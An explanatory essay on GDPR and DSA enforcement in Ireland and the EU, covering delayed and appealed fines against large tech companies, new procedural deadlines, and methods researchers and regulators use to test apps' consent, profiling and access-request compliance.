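The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* table, last updated on 20 April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines since 2020. About 99.5% of that sum was under appeal, including Meta's €390 million. Organisations had paid about €20 million, €17 million of it from a single fine on Meta in 2022. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that by September the total imposed had reached about €4.5 billion, but barely €20 million had been paid.

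These totals include fines as soon as the DPC imposes them, even though a court may later reduce or annul some. The DPC cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending. It said it considered none of the fines uncollectable, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The tiny share collected is therefore evidence of delay, but it doesn't mean the companies will never pay.

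Companies can appeal fines quickly. On 13 November 2026, after an inquiry that began in January 2020, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an €11 million fine against Tinder's operator over its handling of users' data requests. Three days later, The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) reported that the company had challenged the fine in court.

Some appeals spend years on procedure. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reports that LinkedIn's appeal against its 2024 fine has reached the Supreme Court, but only on preliminary issues, including what kind of appeal the law allows and whether LinkedIn can introduce new evidence.

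WhatsApp's case has taken longer still. The DPC began investigating the company's privacy information in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in August 2021, after the EDPB had found additional breaches and required a higher fine. WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in the General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022 without examining the merits because it found that the company could challenge only the final Irish decision, before an Irish court.

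On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed, holding that the board's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it bound the authorities and left them no discretion over its result (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). The case went back to the General Court, which must now decide whether the board was right. The judgment could also allow similar challenges by Meta and TikTok to proceed, according to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026).

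The judgment closes a gap, because a company should be able to challenge the body that in effect decided its case. But companies can now challenge both the board in the EU courts and the lead authority in the national courts. This needn't double the delay if the cases run at the same time. In May 2025 Ireland's Court of Appeal refused to pause a Meta appeal until the WhatsApp case ended, and held that judges should grant such pauses sparingly.

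An appeal can also delay an order to change a practice. In November 2025 Ireland's High Court paused orders concerning TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China, but required TikTok to tell users more about the transfers in the meantime. The court decided that appeal faster than most. In June 2026, 13 months after the DPC's decision, it upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that the court also told the DPC to reconsider the order suspending the transfers.

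### Amazon's annulled fine

Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, leads cases against Amazon. Paperjam's *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* reports that in 2019, after a complaint in France, the CNPD began investigating how Amazon used personal data for interest-based advertising. In July 2021 it fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR. A tribunal upheld the decision in March 2025, but on 12 March 2026 the Administrative Court annulled the fine.

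The court agreed with the regulator on the main breaches, finding that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for this advertising and had not informed users adequately. However, in December 2023 the CJEU had ruled in another case (C-807/21) that an authority can fine a company only for breaking the law intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had not analysed this in 2021. It must now reassess the penalty, including whether Amazon was negligent (CNPD, 2026).

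Amazon had already changed its practices to comply with the order before the court hearing. But the order had no legal effect while the appeals were pending, so Amazon could lawfully have waited until 2026. If the CNPD finds no negligence, the company will pay nothing for conduct that two courts considered unlawful.

### Critics and regulators on the causes of delay

According to noyb, only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organisation, reported in 2023 that the EDPB had overruled three quarters of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide investigations and demanded tougher action. Both groups argue that slow and lenient enforcement makes breaking the law profitable.

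Neither figure measures leniency directly. Many complaints are minor or unfounded, and a company may fix a problem without being fined. The Irish figure rests on a small number of contested cases, and the board can overrule one part of a draft while accepting the rest. The draft on Facebook is stronger evidence for the critics, because the DPC would have accepted the legal ground that the other authorities rejected.

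Regulators say enforcement is slow because they have to hear both sides, the cases are complex and companies contest each step. A July 2018 complaint about access to data in Meta's "Hive" data store partly supports this. In October 2025 the DPC sent Meta a preliminary draft that proposed fines of €360 million to €430 million. Meta went to court before the DPC had sent a formal draft to the other authorities, arguing that one person's complaint could not lead to orders affecting all users. The High Court rejected this argument in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). Meta's lawsuit doesn't explain why the preliminary draft took more than seven years. The ruling should still help with complaints about recommender systems, since a company usually treats all its users' data the same way.

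The annulment of Amazon's fine is better evidence that regulators have reason to be cautious. The CNPD lost its €746 million fine against Amazon because of a gap in its reasoning, although the case law that exposed the gap did not exist when it wrote the decision.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also has limited resources. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 295 staff and funding of €29.12 million, so Meta's €390 million fine equals more than 13 years of its budget. Fines go to the Irish state rather than the DPC. The DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% in a year. It counts any contact that needs more than an initial reply as a case, including requests for advice, so most were very different from the Meta investigation. Many people used AI to make their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the documents staff had to read.

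The DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints in 2025, concluded 208 and rejected or dismissed 34, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. It had concluded 145 the year before. It also reported 163 amicable resolutions to other authorities, but these may overlap with the 208, so it is unclear from these figures whether the backlog shrank. One of its commissioners named finishing long-running cases as a priority for 2026 (Newman, 2026, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*).

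Some of the delay seems to come from the DPC's own investigations, not only from large companies' lawyers and disputes between countries. A Dublin education board reported a data breach in November 2018, and the DPC fined it €125,000 in June 2025, more than six years later. The board did not contest the fine, yet the court did not confirm it until December.

Enforcement also varies between countries. EU authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to McMahon's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. Ireland imposed €531 million, almost half of the total, and nearly all of that was one fine on TikTok. A country's annual total therefore depends heavily on which companies have their headquarters there and when large cases end.

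### New deadlines from April 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases. It entered into force in January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. Its main deadlines and investigation rules cover new cases, so pending complaints will mostly stay under the old procedure.

The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can take up to 12 more in complex cases. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. Authorities can also close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object. For example, if the film company sent Marta the data it had left out of its response to her access request, and she did not object, the case could end there.

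The regulation also sets common rules on what a complaint must contain, so that one authority doesn't reject a form that another has accepted. The lead authority must send the others a summary of the main issues early on. An early summary could have helped in the Facebook case, where the authorities disagreed about the contract ground but exchanged formal objections only after more than three years. Both the company and the complainant will have a right to comment before the decision.

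If these deadlines had applied in 2018, the Facebook draft would have been due after 15 to 27 months instead of 40. The new limits do not cover national court appeals, which have taken longer than any other stage in that case. In 2025 noyb objected that the regulation would make procedures more complicated and favour companies over complainants. The extra hearings do create more steps that can be disputed, but a deadline for the draft is still clearly better than having no deadline.

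### Separate enforcers for the Digital Services Act

If Marta has several complaints about one feed, they may go to different authorities. The DPC would examine whether the film company has a legal ground for profiling her. If the app is an online platform, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would examine whether its terms explain the main ranking parameters under Article 27 of the DSA. In Spain, a Spanish authority enforces the tracker rule. For very large platforms, only the European Commission enforces Article 38, which requires an option not based on profiling, and it shares responsibility for Article 27 with national regulators.

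A single fault can break both laws. If a platform keeps profiling someone who chose the non-profiled feed, for example, the Commission could investigate the failure to provide that feed, and a data protection authority could investigate the unlawful profiling. In its final guidelines, the EDPB says that the authorities must consult each other, partly to avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct. The DPC and Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, signed a cooperation agreement in late 2025. In October 2026, the High Court rejected X's argument that the media regulator had exceeded its powers in handling user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

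The Commission has opened several cases that cover recommender systems. It began proceedings against the online shop AliExpress in March 2024, and in June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the company that included giving clearer information about its recommendations. It opened investigations into Temu in October 2024 and Shein in February 2026 to examine whether these shops disclose their main ranking parameters and offer an easily accessible option for recommendations without profiling.

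The fines provide less evidence about Articles 27 and 38. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, according to Sypher's *Google's €890m penalty signals a harder line on gatekeepers* (2026). Its preliminary findings against AliExpress in 2025 concerned illegal products, so this fine probably had little to do with recommendations. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, partly because of its highly personalised feed. That case is about the duty to limit risks, so TikTok could lose even if it offers an adequate option that doesn't use profiling.

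The Dutch order that Bits of Freedom won against Meta remains the most concrete result on the non-profiled option. The group tested the apps itself, and individuals and researchers can use similar methods on other services.

### Watching what an app sends after a refusal

The simplest test is to refuse consent and record what the app sends. A tester installs the film app on a clean phone and routes its traffic through a program that decrypts and stores each request. She repeats the same sequence of taps before answering the consent screen, after refusing and after accepting, and records the traffic each time. She starts each recording from a fresh installation so that identifiers from an earlier run don't affect it.

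Suppose the app sends the ranking vendor 40 requests after a user consents and 38 after she refuses. If the 38 requests contain a persistent identifier and the films she opened, she has good evidence for a complaint. The similar counts alone wouldn't be enough, because some requests may be strictly necessary, such as those that load a film's picture.

Some apps block this kind of interception. A company can also send everything to its own servers before passing it to the vendor, in which case the tester would see her data reach the company but not where it went next.

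Researchers can automate the same test for websites. *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula et al., 2024) covers about 97,000 sites popular in the EU. The researchers' software visited each site, found the cookie notice and used language models to work out which purposes it declared and what each button did. It then clicked through the choices, including those in settings menus, and compared them with the cookies the site used. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably collected data despite a refusal.

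This result is an estimate because the software had to infer each cookie's purpose, and it sometimes gets this wrong. The study also covered websites of all kinds and did not measure whether they used the data for recommendations. But even if a third of the positive results were wrong, more than 40% of the sites with a refusal option would still be ignoring refusals. Authorities cannot find so many failures by waiting for individual complaints.

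### Comparing feeds with profiling on and off

A different test checks whether the non-profiled option really ignores a person's history. The tester creates three accounts with the same age, country and language. Accounts A and B each play the same 40 horror trailers, and account C plays 40 romance trailers. She then loads all three home screens at the same moment and counts how many of the top 20 films each pair has in common. The results might look like this:

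| Setting | A and B (same history) | A and C (different histories) |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling on | 17 | 3 |
| Profiling off, if the option works | 18 | 18 |
| Profiling off, if it does not | 18 | 9 |

Accounts A and B have the same history, so comparing their recommendations shows how much two lists differ for innocent reasons, such as random variation or a layout experiment. Account C has a different history. If A's list overlaps much less with C's than with B's while profiling is off, the histories are probably still affecting the ranking. The tester should repeat this with many sets of accounts over several days, because one unusual account can distort the result.

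She can extend the test to check whether the company profiles people while the non-profiling option is on, which the EDPB's guidelines say it should not do. With profiling off, she plays 30 trailers for cooking documentaries on A and none on B. She then switches profiling on for both. If cooking films fill A's screen but not B's, the company has used events recorded while profiling was off. If nothing changes, the company may still have stored the events for a later training run or for advertising, so a negative result is less informative than a positive one.

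Artificial accounts behave more simply than people, and a company may detect and block them or treat them differently from real customers. Tests that use them are therefore best at finding clear faults and poor at measuring how often real users experience those faults.

### Using access requests and donated data

Access requests can reveal data that never appear in the traffic. Suppose Marta refuses the pause measurements, then for a week notes each film she opens and a few posters she deliberately looks at for a minute. She then asks the company for her data. If the response contains those pauses, the company recorded them after her refusal. If it leaves out films she noted, it is incomplete. If the notice promises deletion after 24 months but the oldest event is 31 months old, the company has kept data longer than it promised.

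All three checks depend on the company answering honestly. They can prove that it holds data it shouldn't, but an answer that looks complete doesn't prove that it holds nothing else. Spotify and Netflix both gave incomplete answers for years before a regulator ruled on them.

People can also give their data to researchers, who can see patterns that no individual could. In 2024 Vombatkere and colleagues studied TikTok histories that 347 people had obtained from the company and donated. They estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos people saw reflected their earlier behaviour. A company that described its feed as mostly unpersonalised would struggle to explain such a result.

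In 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls using data donated by volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. The button triggered one of YouTube's own controls for some volunteers and did nothing for a control group. The study covered 22,722 people and more than 567 million recommendations. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%.

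The random assignment makes this strong evidence that the buttons had little effect for these users. The volunteers chose to join a study of bad recommendations, so they may not be typical. A weak button does not automatically breach the law, because the GDPR does not entitle people to a feed they like. But if a service tells users that a control stops certain recommendations, a study like this can test whether it does.

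### Duties that only an inspection can check

| Duty | What an outsider can check | What requires internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether it names the companies that the app contacts directly | Whether it covers every use and recipient |
| Legal ground | Whether the company states one | Whether its tests show that it needs the data |
| Consent | Whether the app sends data after a refusal | What the servers do with data already collected |
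| Non-profiled option | Whether histories change the list | Whether the company still builds profiles |
| Access | Whether known events are missing | Whether unknown labels or embeddings are missing |
| Deletion | Whether deleted history reappears | Whether copies remain in back-ups, training files and models |
| Breach reporting | Whether leaked data circulate without a warning | When the company became aware, and which breaches it never reported |

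Data protection authorities can order a company of any size to hand over information, and can inspect its premises and equipment. The DSA adds two more ways to examine the largest platforms. They must pay for an independent audit every year, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study risks to society. Neither applies to the film app, so only an authority could force the company to give access to its systems.

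The authority can use outside tests to decide where to inspect. If Marta's diary shows that the app recorded pauses after she refused, inspectors can start with the software that checks consent instead of reviewing the whole company. To test deletion, an authority could create ten accounts, let them build up a history and ask the company to erase five. It could then search the next weekly training file for the codes of all ten. The file should contain the codes of the five remaining accounts and none of the deleted ones. If the deleted accounts' codes are still there, the authority has found the fault within about a week.
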